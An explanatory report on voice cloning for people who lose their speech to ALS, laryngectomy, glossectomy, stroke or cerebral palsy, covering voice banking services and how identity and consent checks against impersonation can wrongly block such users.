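# How safeguards against voice impersonation affect people who clone their own voices because of speech loss

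## Speech loss, voice cloning and the problem of impersonation

A voice clone is a speech synthesiser that reads any typed text in a particular person's voice. People who are losing their speech, or have already lost it, clone their own voices so that their speech device sounds like them. Others clone someone else's voice to steal money or fake statements by politicians. Companies that offer cloning try to prevent such impersonation by checking identity and consent, but these checks sometimes also block people with speech loss from cloning their own voices.

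Self-cloning means cloning one's own voice, alone or with a helper who follows one's instructions. Impersonation means using a person's voice or likeness without permission so that others mistake the result for that person.

### How people lose their speech

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), called motor neurone disease (MND) in Britain, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Most people with ALS develop dysarthria, which is slurred, slow or weak speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. For about a third, it is the first symptom. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* (Cave, 2024) reports that more than 80% become unable to communicate their daily needs by natural speech. *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Pasqualucci, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025) puts the share who lose natural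 communication at 80 to 95%. Both papers draw on earlier clinical literature, possibly the same studies, so their figures may not be independent.

How fast people with ALS lose speech depends a good deal on where the disease begins. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* estimates that in about a quarter of patients it begins in the nerve pathways that serve the mouth and throat (bulbar onset). These patients lose speech early. In most others, the arms or legs weaken first (spinal or limb onset). *Rate of speech decline in individuals with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports that the median time from first symptoms to speech loss with bulbar onset was about 23 months if speech loss is defined as a speaking rate below 120 words a minute, and 32 months if it is defined as intelligibility below 85%. Among people with spinal onset, 60% still had functional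 speech at 60 months. Cave's statement that speech is frequently lost within 18 months therefore describes a fast course that many patients do not have.

Diagnosis can take up to a year, and Pasqualucci and colleagues note that speech appears to slow well before doctors confirm the disease. Some people therefore hear about recording their voice after it has begun to change. *Voice banking*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists, mentions patients' frustration at not hearing about it sooner.

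A total laryngectomy, by contrast, takes away the voice in a day. The operation, usually for advanced cancer of the larynx or lower throat, removes the larynx and vocal folds and leaves the patient breathing through an opening in the neck, as *Communicative Adaptations After Laryngectomy* describes. Patients then learn a substitute, and *Dysphagia After Total Laryngectomy* lists the usual ones: an electrolarynx, a buzzing device that supplies the missing vibration from outside; oesophageal speech, which uses air from the gullet; and tracheoesophageal speech, in which a small valve lets air from the lungs into the gullet. Patients who learn one of these can talk, and may talk well, but their voice no longer resembles the old one.

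A glossectomy, the removal of part or all of the tongue, leaves the vocal folds in place but damages articulation. The extent of the damage depends on how much tissue the surgeon removes and from where. *Oral cancer and the impact of glossectomy* adds that voice quality and resonance also suffer because the operation changes the volume of the mouth.

Stroke comes without warning and often impairs speech or language. *COS-Speech*, a plan for research on dysarthria after stroke, reports that 52% of survivors have dysarthria, 41% have aphasia (difficulty with language itself), and 28% have both. Estimates vary widely, though, and *Communication partner training for student health and social care professionals* cites studies in which 24% to 69% have dysarthria and 7% to 77% have aphasia. A voice clone speaks typed text, so it can do a lot for a person with dysarthria alone but much less for a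 person who struggles to find the words.

Cerebral palsy is a lifelong disorder of movement and posture that begins very early. *Factors influencing poor communication function in children with cerebral palsy* reports that 21 to 36% of children with the condition have dysarthria that makes them hard to understand, and 19 to 32% have no functional speech. A person who has never spoken has no earlier voice to recover. The RCSLT describes an alternative in which somebody else donates a recorded voice of a suitable age and accent. The donor's permission gives the user the right to the voice, but a comparison with the user's own speech would find no match.

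### Talking through a device

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) refers to devices and methods that supplement or replace speech, including gestures, symbol cards and electronic devices with voice output. Cave reports that up to 90% of people with ALS eventually rely on some form of AAC. With a typical electronic aid, the user selects letters, words or whole sentences with a finger, a switch or their eyes, and the device reads them out in a synthetic voice.

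Communication aids are slow. Cave gives a rate of 8 to 20 words a minute, while *Rate of speech decline* uses 120 as the lower limit of functional speech. A cloned voice does not make the aids faster, and people who plan to use one do not always realise this. However, friends and family can usually recognise a personal voice, whereas the stock voices on AAC devices are generic and many users share the same one. Patients who chose to make a personal voice told researchers that they hoped to keep their identity and their social and working lives. Others declined because they thought no synthetic voice could replace their own. In guidance from about 2020, the RCSLT said it knew of no research that had measured the value of a personal voice in everyday conversation. The case for cloning therefore rested at that point on reports from patients, relatives and therapists, which are decent evidence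 that people want it but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

Under the same guidance, people read between 350 and 1,600 set phrases, which takes an hour or two, to build a synthetic voice. Most therapists then knew voice banking as this kind of recording, made before speech is lost. Current systems need far less from the speaker because the developer has already trained a neural network on a very large collection of speech by many people, together with the text of what they said. From this the network learns how writing corresponds to sound and how voices differ. To clone a voice, the software takes a short sample and extracts a numerical description of features such as pitch, timbre and accent. The network then generates speech from any new text to fit that description. A few seconds of audio can give a recognisable likeness. Several minutes of clean speech usually give a better one,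 partly because the service can use them to adjust the network itself to the speaker.

This procedure requires only a recording of the speaker, who need not be present, willing or alive. The result depends heavily on the speech in the recording. The RCSLT warns that recordings of dysarthric speech produce a dysarthric synthetic voice. Some users find that acceptable, but many would rather sound as they did before they fell ill. For them the best source is often an old recording made for another purpose, such as a voicemail or a family video, which an impersonator could also use.

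### What impersonators do with it

In a common fraud called the "distress" scam, a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild or other relative who is in trouble and needs money at once. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts reported losses to distress scams at more than $5 million in 2025. The bureau also describes criminals who clone an executive's voice to order a wire transfer.

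The larger official totals cover much more than voice cloning. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted that the bureau had not published such a breakdown before, so the figures can't show a trend. About 70% of the losses came from investment fraud, where the AI could equally be a chatbot script, a fake video or a cloned voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported in June 2026 that people had lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level, but that total covers every method, including text messages. The $5 million is the closest either agency comes to a figure for cloned voices, and it is surely too low, since it leaves out unreported crimes and cloned voices used in other kinds of fraud. Still,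 it suggests that voice cloning accounts for a small part of what imposters take.

Voice impersonation can do more than financial harm. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there answered calls in which what sounded like President Biden told them to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, describes how the message was made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script that included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. The magician ran it through software from the cloning company ElevenLabs and sent back two finished versions at 10:13. The fee was $150. By the following evening, a calling firm had placed 9,581 calls. Biden neither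 took part in the recording nor authorised it, so the sample of his voice must have come from something he had said elsewhere.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, though the offence was the calls' false caller ID, which displayed a number belonging to the household of a former state party chair. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a jury acquitted him of all the state criminal charges in June 2025. He had admitted creating the calls and, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, testified that he meant them as a warning about AI. Punishment after the event was slow and only partly addressed the impersonation. That is a fair argument for stopping such a clone before anyone hears it, and the company that makes the clone is the first party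 able to do so.

### Why the audio does not settle it

A man who has ALS and cannot speak might clone his voice from a recording of a speech he gave at his sister's wedding in 2015. He might upload the recording to a cloning service himself or ask his daughter to do it. A stranger might also find it on the sister's public page and upload it. The service would receive the same file and produce the same clone each time. The intended effect doesn't distinguish these cases either, because the man and the stranger both want his family to hear the voice and think of him. The cases differ in who authorised the clone and what it will be used for, and the service can't determine either from the recording.

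A service therefore has to look for other evidence, and it usually asks the customer to speak. It may ask the voice's owner to read aloud a consent statement, a set text that permits the clone, or to read new words into the microphone on the spot. Software then compares the recording with the uploaded sample. This is a reasonable test for most customers. A stranger with a wedding video normally cannot produce new speech in the voice of the man in it, but neither can the man himself if he has lost his speech. Because the check treats the ability to speak as proof of permission, it fails the people who most need a clone, even when they consent.

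Permission can also be narrower than a check assumes. A man may authorise a clone of his voice for conversation without agreeing to let someone else in the house use it to phone his bank. A service that correctly let him make the clone could still be used to impersonate him months later.

### Two kinds of error

A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks someone entitled to a voice from creating or later using it. A false acceptance occurs when the safeguard lets through someone who is not entitled to the voice. The false refusal rate is the share of entitled people the safeguard blocks, and the false acceptance rate is the share of unentitled people it lets through.

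A low overall false refusal rate can hide a much higher rate among people with impaired speech. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply to clone their own voices and that 100 of them have impaired speech. If a check refuses 60% of those 100 and 1% of the other 9,900, it refuses 159 people in total, and its overall false refusal rate is only 1.6%.

There is also a trade-off between the two errors. When software scores how similar two recordings are, someone has to choose the passing score. Raising it keeps out more impostors, but also more people whose voices have changed. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence about who is asking.

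A false acceptance can hurt the voice's owner and anyone the clone deceives, which in the New Hampshire case meant thousands of strangers. A false refusal hurts one person and perhaps a family, and it gets no news coverage. Time matters a great deal to that person. Cave gives the usual life expectancy in ALS as two to three years from the first symptoms, so a three-month appeal may use up a tenth of it.

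### Three points of refusal

A person can meet a refusal when the clone is made, when it speaks, or when others receive the speech.

A service can refuse to create a clone because the customer failed a reading or a voice comparison, or because the voice is on a list of public figures it will not clone. A consent check at this stage could have stopped the Biden recording. A person with speech loss who is refused at this stage does not lose a voice they already use, and can sometimes try another company.

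If the clone runs on the provider's computers, each new sentence passes through the provider's systems, even after the user has come to depend on the voice. The provider can reject a particular text or close the account. A filter at this point might have caught a message in a president's voice telling people not to vote. The same power lets a company interrupt an AAC user's conversation, or take away a voice that the family has come to know as the user's own.

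The last refusal comes from people and systems that had no part in making the clone, such as a bank's telephone system, a platform that screens for synthetic audio, or a cousin who has read about distress scams and hangs up. They cannot check what the owner proved when the clone was made, because the audio carries no record of it. A detector that flags the man's call as synthetic speech is correct, but whoever runs it makes an error if they treat synthetic speech as impersonation.

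## How to bank or rebuild a voice

People should record their voice before anything is wrong with it, so the process ideally starts with an early referral to a speech and language therapist. In its June 2020 factsheet *Supporting people with voice banking and message banking*, the RCSLT asks therapy services to accept people whose speech is still normal, including those awaiting a diagnosis. In Britain a GP, a neurologist or an MND care centre can make the referral, according to the MND Association's comparison chart *Voice banking services*, last revised in October 2025. Patients can also ask for a referral themselves.

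Referrals for voice banking often come late. *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025) describes the case of Ian Barry, an Australian film and television director who began to slur slightly in 2008, learned that he had MND in 2015, and first heard of voice banking in 2024. The delay was partly due to his doctors, but Barry had also convinced himself that his voice would hold. His speech pathologist and co-author, Sarah El-Wahsh, says that many people with MND reach her after their voice has already changed a good deal. Early in her career, she was nervous about raising the subject. She later cloned her own voice, partly to learn the process and partly so that she could play Barry the result.

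### Recording messages and recording a voice

Therapists usually discuss message banking and voice banking together. Message banking means recording whole phrases in one's natural voice for later playback. People record "I love you", a joke, a story or a characteristic sound. Voice banking means recording speech to build a synthetic voice. The synthetic voice can say any sentence, including ones the person never recorded, but with less feeling than a banked message, which has the speaker's real intonation. The RCSLT describes the two as complementary and notes that people often do both at once.

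People can bank messages without a commercial provider. Nilson's slides for the ALS Association, an American charity, describe the steps (*Voice Preservation*, May 2024). The person records messages on a handheld recorder or with a phone app, uploads the files to a website that stores them, and imports them into the communication device. Nilson advises against recording directly into the device's own software.

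For voice banking, the provider usually supplies sentences that together cover the combinations of sounds in the language. The MND Association recommends recording them on a computer with a headset microphone. Some services accept a phone or tablet, but others find that a computer gives better recordings. Long scripts are tiring to read, and Tony, a shopkeeper with MND quoted by the RCSLT, took about three weeks to finish his. *Making my voice and owning its future* (Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes how SpeakUnique, a company that grew out of the University of Edinburgh, turned the script into an e-book about living with MND, *I Will Always Be Me*, which takes less than half an hour to read aloud.

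It makes sense to keep the original files, whatever the provider does with them. Rosie, a woman in the RCSLT's factsheet, turned down voice banking because she expected "just another robotic voice", but she banked more than 30 minutes of messages for her family. She could use those recordings to make a synthetic voice later if she changed her mind, and it would probably now be much better than anything available when she declined.

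### Building the voice and installing it

Some services require the speaker to read a new text live into the microphone before the provider's software builds the voice. Building it can take from under a minute to several days. The user then loads the finished voice into an AAC app or a dedicated device, often with help from the therapist or the device's supplier.

In May 2024 Nilson praised AI voices as very realistic, down to the breaths and the "ums", but warned that they were hard to load onto speech-generating devices, needed an internet connection and added a delay to an already slow way of talking. In October 2025, however, the MND Association listed ElevenLabs voices as compatible with most of the common AAC programs, including Grid 3, Communicator 5 and Predictable. The voices still needed a connection, but users could download saved phrases for use offline, such as in a hospital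 with poor reception or when the provider's servers fail.

Someone who types today may need a different device in two years, such as one that lets them select letters with their eyes. Apple's Personal Voice runs only on Apple products, and Nilson cautions that few eye-controlled devices use Apple's mobile system and that those have limited features. The suggested workaround is to make one voice with Apple and a second with another service.

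### Comparing the services

The chart covers four services and endorses none of them. Its entry for Apple gives a minimum of 150 phrases, which holds only for older phones. Apple's *New features available with iOS 26* (2025) announced faster creation of Personal Voices. According to the company's list, as quoted by the technology site 9to5Mac, a user records ten phrases and the voice takes less than a minute to make. Two months after the release, Karok (2025) reported on an Apple accessibility forum, in *interesting observation with personal voice if non-ai enabled phone is used*, that an iPhone 14 Pro Max still required 150. Another user replied that an iPhone 17 Pro Max had required ten and that the new voice seemed better than one made two years earlier. The chart also leaves out Mexican Spanish, which iDownloadBlog's *How to clone your voice on iPhone, iPad, and Mac* lists alongside English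 and Mandarin.

With those corrections, the four services compare as follows. Prices are from October 2025.

| Service | Cost | Minimum recording | Languages | Offline use | Old recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Free for people with MND, with a code from the charity | 30 seconds for an instant clone, 10 minutes for a professional one | 32 | Saved phrases only | Yes |
| Acapela My Own Voice | Free for people with MND through the charity; otherwise about £90 a year or £895 outright | 50 phrases (8 to 10 minutes) | 25 | Yes | None listed |
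| Apple Personal Voice | Free | 10 phrases on newer devices, 150 on older ones | English, Mandarin, Mexican Spanish | Yes | No |
| SpeakUnique | Free for people with MND through the charity; otherwise £175 to £300 | 125 sentences, or 2 minutes of existing audio | English | Not stated | Yes |

An English speaker with a recent iPhone and healthy speech has little reason not to make an Apple voice, which is free and takes a few minutes. It is a weaker choice as the only voice. Acapela's voice works offline, which matters a lot to someone who will depend on the device all day. Of these four services, Polish speakers can use ElevenLabs or Acapela, Hindi speakers can use only ElevenLabs, and speakers of Kannada, a language with tens of millions of speakers in southern India, can use none.

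The charity's funding is for people with MND. A person about to have a laryngectomy might therefore have to pay for a service that someone with MND gets free, unless a hospital or another charity covers it.

### Healthy speech, damaged speech and old recordings

A person whose speech is still healthy can use any of the four services, and the choice depends mostly on language, device and cost.

The choice matters far more once speech has changed. Barry first tried software that asked for 50 set phrases. It copied his current voice, slow and blurred after years of decline, and listening to it made him wonder whether to go on. In 2025 El-Wahsh introduced him to ElevenLabs. Luckily, he had old interviews on file, and the software used a short sample to produce a fluent voice that closely resembled his speech before the disease. Barry and El-Wahsh compare two products on one man, using different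 recordings, so the improvement can't all be credited to newer software. Having a recording of his healthy voice was probably at least as important.

People who have no such recording can try voice repair. The developer keeps the features that still identify the speaker and replaces damaged ones, such as slurred consonants or uneven timing, with patterns from healthy speakers. In October 2025, SpeakUnique charged £250 for this and £175 for an ordinary voice. The result is partly a guess about how the person used to sound, and El-Wahsh warns that such alternatives can cost more and feel less personal than a voice recorded early. People with mild damage do not always need repair. Nilson thinks recording is still worthwhile with mild or even moderate changes, because the result will sound more like the person than a stock voice does.

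People who can no longer speak have to rely on old recordings, which ElevenLabs and SpeakUnique both accept. For its professional clone, ElevenLabs takes up to 100 files, including voicemails, WhatsApp messages and the sound from videos, so a family can combine short recordings to reach the required ten minutes.

Rebuilding a voice now takes far less old audio than it once did. In 2010 the Scottish company CereProc made a voice for the film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his speech to cancer. Preece and colleagues point out that his was a special case, because his television work had left hours of broadcast-quality recordings. In 2024 doctors in Rhode Island needed only 15 seconds of audio from an old video to clone the voice of Alexis Bogan, a young woman who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. They used OpenAI's Voice Engine, according to a case report in *NEJM AI*, and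 Bogan could then type on her phone and hear the words in her earlier voice. A single case can't show how often 15 seconds will be enough. Her doctors also had access only through a small trial, because OpenAI was withholding Voice Engine from general release over the danger of misuse.

Some people have neither speech nor recordings. Brian, another patient in the RCSLT's factsheet, heard about voice banking only after his larynx had been removed, and neither a voice prosthesis nor an electrolarynx had worked for him. His cousin Bill, who was about the same age and had the same accent, offered his own voice. People used to confuse the two on the phone. The therapist visited Bill separately to make sure he had thought it through, and Bill said he was comfortable partly because he seldom saw Brian and so would rarely hear "himself". Brian said he felt more inclined to talk to people than he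 had with a generic voice. SpeakUnique also sells a "voice design" for £300, the most expensive of its three options.

### When an operation sets the date

ALS usually leaves months in which to record. Surgery for cancer may leave days, and the tumour may have damaged the voice already.

*Text-to-speech synthesis as an alternative communication means after total laryngectomy* (Repova, Zabrodsky and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how many patients manage to bank their voices. The team offered voice banking to 61 consecutive patients awaiting removal of the larynx in Prague in 2015 and 2016. Surgery there normally took place two to six weeks after diagnosis. None of the 61 still had a normal voice. The team judged 31 unsuitable because their voices were too poor or they did not cooperate well enough. Of the other 30, 18 completed a usable recording. Those 18 read between 210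 and 1,400 sentences, 596 on average, under the supervision of trained staff. Seven began using their synthetic voice soon after surgery, and six were still using it when the team wrote up the study.

About one patient in nine ever used the voice. The recording process accounts for some of the losses. Patients had to travel to the sessions, and the team suspects that this put some off. A system that needs a minute of speech would presumably have kept more of the 30, but it would not have improved the voices of those the team turned away for poor quality. Hoarseness need not rule a patient out, though. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System* (Szklanny and Lachowicz, 2022) describes a hoarse patient in Poland who read 2,150 sentences in two two-hour sessions at home, finishing a few hours before going into hospital. Twenty-five experts rated the patient's synthetic voice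 69.4 out of 100 for quality, compared with 63.6 for one that the researchers had trained on a professional speaker reading the same sentences. This result comes from only one patient, who was unusually determined.

Some patients also had no lasting need for a synthetic voice, and shorter recordings would not have changed that. Eleven of the 18 patients in Prague received a voice prosthesis during the operation. They used the synthetic voice most in the first week, when they could not speak at all, and less once the prosthesis worked. For these patients the clone was mainly a temporary aid, and their use of it may have fallen simply because they had recovered a faster way to talk.

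Such patients may eventually no longer have to choose between speed and their old voice. *A Voice Conversion System from Electrolarynx Speech to Preoperative Patient's Speech* (Nishio, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes Japan's "Save the Voice Project", which records people before a laryngectomy. After surgery, the patient talks with an electrolarynx instead of typing, and software converts the buzzing speech into their earlier voice. The published evaluation covers one patient.

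A hospital in Bengaluru has tried the short-recording approach with tongue cancer patients. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* (Dange, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes 34 people who were about to lose half or more of the tongue. Each talked about their life and family for 30 to 60 seconds into an iPhone in a soundproofed room, but eight of the recordings were still too poor to use. For each of the other 26 patients, 15 of whom spoke Kannada, an open-source model called IndicF5 used a clip of 10 to 12 seconds to generate two speech samples, one reading a standard passage and one repeating the patient's own words. The work took about half an hour per voice on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection.

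The researchers used three speaker verification programs to test how closely the clones resembled the patients' voices. These programs score how likely it is that two recordings come from the same person. Each one converts a recording to a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists agree, with 1 as a perfect match. The clones' average scores were 0.93, 0.97 and 0.81. These scores mean little alone because each program has its own scale, so the researchers also compared different parts of each patient's original recording with one another, and each patient's recording with everyone else's. The clones generally scored about as high as the patient's own speech and well above other people's.

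That is a good result, but all the genuine speech for each patient came from one short recording, so the study could not test whether the clone matched how the person sounded on another day. The authors also acknowledge that the sample that repeated the patient's own words had an advantage. The programs did not always agree. One man's clone scored 0.96 on one program and 0.50 on another.

After surgery, the patients rated their voice clones on an unvalidated questionnaire. They gave about 4.5 out of 5 for whether the voice was recognisably theirs and whether they would trust it to speak for them. They averaged only about 2.5 for emotional acceptance, which covered comfort and distress on hearing the voice. Family members' ratings were roughly half a point higher. Patients may have found the clone hard to listen to because they heard it so soon after losing their original voice, but the study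 did not examine the reasons.

It also did not test whether anyone used the voice to communicate. Twenty-one of the 26 had lost about half the tongue, and many of them may not need a device for long. *Prognostic Value of Primary Total Glossectomy in Tongue Cancer* (Sreeram, Dange and colleagues, 2025) cites pooled figures showing that 91% of patients can achieve intelligible speech even after removal of the whole tongue. Intelligibility is a modest standard, but the figure suggests that many of these clones, too, would be used mostly during recovery.

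### How much people use their own voice, and what it is worth to them

Casey Harrell, who has ALS and whose speech is very hard to understand, is at the other extreme. In 2023 surgeons at the University of California, Davis, placed four sets of electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a computer turns the signals into text on a screen and can read each sentence aloud in a synthetic copy of his voice from before the disease.

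*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly two years of Harrell's use of the system. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, several times the speed of typical AAC. Once his carers could set it up without a researcher present, he averaged 9.5 hours a day. He kept a full-time job. These totals cover all his use of the implant, with or without the optional spoken output, and the study does not report how often he turned that on. They still show how much a person with severe speech loss will say when a device is fast enough. Harrell used the system on 444 days, averaging about 410 sentences a day. If someone talked that much through a clone on a company's servers, a filter that wrongly blocked one sentence in a thousand would interrupt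 them every two or three days.

In UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), Harrell describes watching his wife's eyes when she hears the voice, and letting his daughter, who barely remembers him talking, know "what I used to sound like".

Some people value a cloned voice that they rarely use. Barry can still talk, and he calls his clone "vocal insurance". In May 2025 he used it to play an eight-minute statement to a parliamentary inquiry about a land dispute. The statement could include the long words he has to avoid when he speaks, and he noticed that the Minister listened without interrupting and took notes. Two of the patients in Prague also kept the synthetic voice for particular jobs after learning to speak with a prosthesis. A university lecturer uses it for prepared lectures and answers students' questions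 with his prosthesis, and a government psychologist uses it to read out instructions to police applicants. Counting hours of use would understate how much all three depend on the voice, because they use it at moments that matter to their work or their home.

Others choose it for everyday use. A Czech man who lost his larynx told AFP that he was "not very good" with his prosthesis and preferred to type and let the app speak in his own voice (New Vision, *New app gives throat cancer patients their voice back*).

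Studies report satisfied users much more often than they measure a benefit. *Innovation, Adaptation, and Human Dignity in Assistive Robotics in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a review, reports that quality of life in ALS is largely independent of physical function, except that people with impaired speech rate their lives as worse. This is a reason to help them communicate, but it doesn't show how much of that help has to be in their own voice. Repova and colleagues state that quality of life improved for all their users, and their patients' average score on a voice handicap questionnaire did fall, from 52.9 before surgery to 44.8 some months after treatment. But many had working prostheses by then, over a third did not answer the follow-up questions on quality of life, and there was no comparison group with a stock voice. Settling whether a personal voice helps more than a generic one would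 require randomly assigning people to one or the other, which none of the studies described here did.

Some people also come to feel that a stock voice is their own. Jamie Preece, the first author of Preece and colleagues, has cerebral palsy and uses a commercial voice called Graham. He chose it as "the least unsuitable" of those available and later discovered that many of his friends had the same one, so somebody else can get the credit for his idea in a meeting. Preece is a proud Yorkshireman, and when a company brought out a Yorkshire voice, people assumed he would switch. He tried it, but the accent was from the wrong part of the county. After 12 years with Graham, he would not change: "to me, it is now my voice."

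## How services check that a voice belongs to the person cloning it

A cloning service can ask customers to promise that the voice is theirs, record new speech or prove their identity. It can also compare the voice with voices it refuses to clone. Most services combine several of these checks, and the combination often depends on the kind of clone the customer wants.

### A ticked box

The simplest check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. It may stop people who had not thought about permission, and it gives the company grounds to close an account if the declaration turns out to be false, but it won't stop anyone who is prepared to lie. Because the check requires no speech or hand movement, someone who types with their eyes can tick the box themselves, or a relative can do it for them.

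In early 2025 several well-known services asked for little more than this. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings with six companies' tools. It also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which not all of them answered. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published that March, found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) names the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, each of which required only a ticked box or a similar declaration. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, most of the six required only a name and an email address from new customers.

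The other two companies had somewhat better checks. Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI required speech recorded in real time for a first clone. The investigators bypassed both checks, although the Resemble AI clone was unconvincing. This may explain why press counts differ. NBC Miami reported that five of the six companies had safeguards that were easy to bypass, and singled out Descript's as somewhat effective.

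The study used one person's voice, so it shows that an unauthorised clone was possible at these companies but not how often such attempts succeed. It also tested only for false acceptances, so its results would favour a service that refused every customer. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the study's recommendations included requiring unique audio consent statements. People without speech could not record such a statement, though they can tick the consent box it would replace.

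ElevenLabs had more safeguards than the finding suggests. In its reply, reported in Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, the company said it screens customers, checks voices with what it calls a captcha, and keeps a list of blocked public figures. But the captcha applies to professional clones, the company's higher-quality kind. The investigators probably made an instant clone, because they paid $5 and ElevenLabs' cheapest plans do not include professional clones.

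ElevenLabs still treats its professional tool differently from cloning in general. Its *Safety* describes technological verification as a condition for using the professional tool. For cloning in general, its *An update on our preparation for elections* lists contact and payment details and blocked voices as safeguards. Speechify has since changed its procedure much more than ElevenLabs has. The findings on the other four companies are more than a year and a half old and may no longer hold.

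Companies are still under pressure to do more. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asks the FTC to investigate firms that facilitate voice-cloning scams. In April 2026, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ElevenLabs' chief executive about voice cloning.

### A recorded consent statement

A recorded consent statement requires the user to make the promise aloud. If the service checks only the words, it can confirm that someone agreed, but not that this person owns the voice, because nothing links the statement to the voice sample. The requirement may still deter casual pranksters, who would have to record themselves lying.

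Other companies use Microsoft's personal voice feature to build cloning into their own products. The speaker records a statement that gives their name, names the company and acknowledges that it will use their recordings "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". Microsoft then checks that the same person is speaking in the statement and the training audio. Both must be in the same language, and the names the company enters must match those in the statement.

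A match is good evidence that the person who gave permission is the person whose voice the company will clone. It stops a customer from consenting on behalf of a stranger. It can't show whether the speaker was under pressure or understood what the company would do with the clone. The speaker has to say only one sentence of about 25 words, but their voice must still resemble the one in the training audio.

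Microsoft accepts the statement either as a recording made in its web portal or as an existing file. Accepting files could help people who expect to lose their speech. A woman newly diagnosed with ALS could record the statement while her voice is healthy and submit it a year later, provided she knew when she recorded it which company would make the clone. But someone else could submit the file without her involvement, and it doesn't show whether she still agrees.

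### How software compares two voices

Services match voices using speaker verification software. The Bengaluru team used such software to rate its clones of tongue cancer patients' voices, but services use the score to decide whether to make a clone at all.

A neural network first turns each recording into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, often a few hundred of them. The developer has trained the network on recordings of many speakers, so that two recordings of one person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, whatever the person is saying. Recordings of different people give vectors that point in different directions. The software then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is called their cosine similarity:

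similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The upper part multiplies each number in one vector by its counterpart in the other and adds the results. The lower part multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

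In a simplified example with vectors of three numbers, an uploaded sample gives (2, 1, 2), a reading by the customer gives (2, 2, 1), and a reading by somebody else gives (1, −2, 2). Each vector has a length of 3. Against the sample, the customer's reading scores (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or about 0.89, and the other person's scores (2 − 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.44.

The passing score is called the threshold. Suppose that ten people each compare a new reading with old recordings of their own voice, and that ten strangers each try to pass for someone else. With invented scores, the results might be:

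- Owners: 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.48, 0.39
- Strangers: 0.56, 0.47, 0.41, 0.33, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.05

| Threshold | Owners refused | Strangers let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.45 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No threshold separates every owner from every stranger, because the lowest-scoring owner is at 0.39 and the highest-scoring stranger is at 0.56. The owner at 0.39 might have a cold, a bad microphone or a disease that has changed their voice since the old recording, and the service can't tell which from the score.

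Delivery alone can change the similarity score substantially. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Turkish speech synthesiser, measured how closely one synthetic voice matched its own plain delivery when the system was told to change speaking style. Similarity fell from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. Synthetic voices may not vary in the way that people's do, but the result is a reason not to treat the score as a fixed property of a person.

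The score also measures only resemblance, so it cannot show whether a living person produced the sound, or when. Services with stricter checks therefore ask the speaker to say a new phrase.

### Reading a new phrase on the spot

In a live reading, speech recognition software checks that the customer has read the new phrase on the screen, and speaker verification checks the voice. If both checks pass, someone with the right voice appears to have said a phrase they had no reason to have recorded already.

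This check stops a stranger who has only an old video of the person. Determined impersonators can sometimes get round it, as they can with every check described here. To pass, the speaker must be able to see and read the text, and say it clearly enough for the software to recognise the words. Their voice must also be close to the one in the sample, and there is usually a time limit.

ElevenLabs requires a live reading, called Voice Captcha, for every professional clone. Its *Professional Voice Cloning* advises customers to use the same or similar equipment as they used for their samples and to read in a similar tone and style. It also warns them to read each line only once, because repeating a line can make the check fail. This advice is harder to follow for someone who stumbles over a word and starts again, or whose samples date from before their illness.

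A customer who uses up all the attempts can wait 24 hours and try again, or write to support, who will reset the attempts if everything looks correct. For developers who build the check into their own software, ElevenLabs' *Verify PVC verification captcha* specifies an audio recording of the user, and a video or document cannot be submitted instead.

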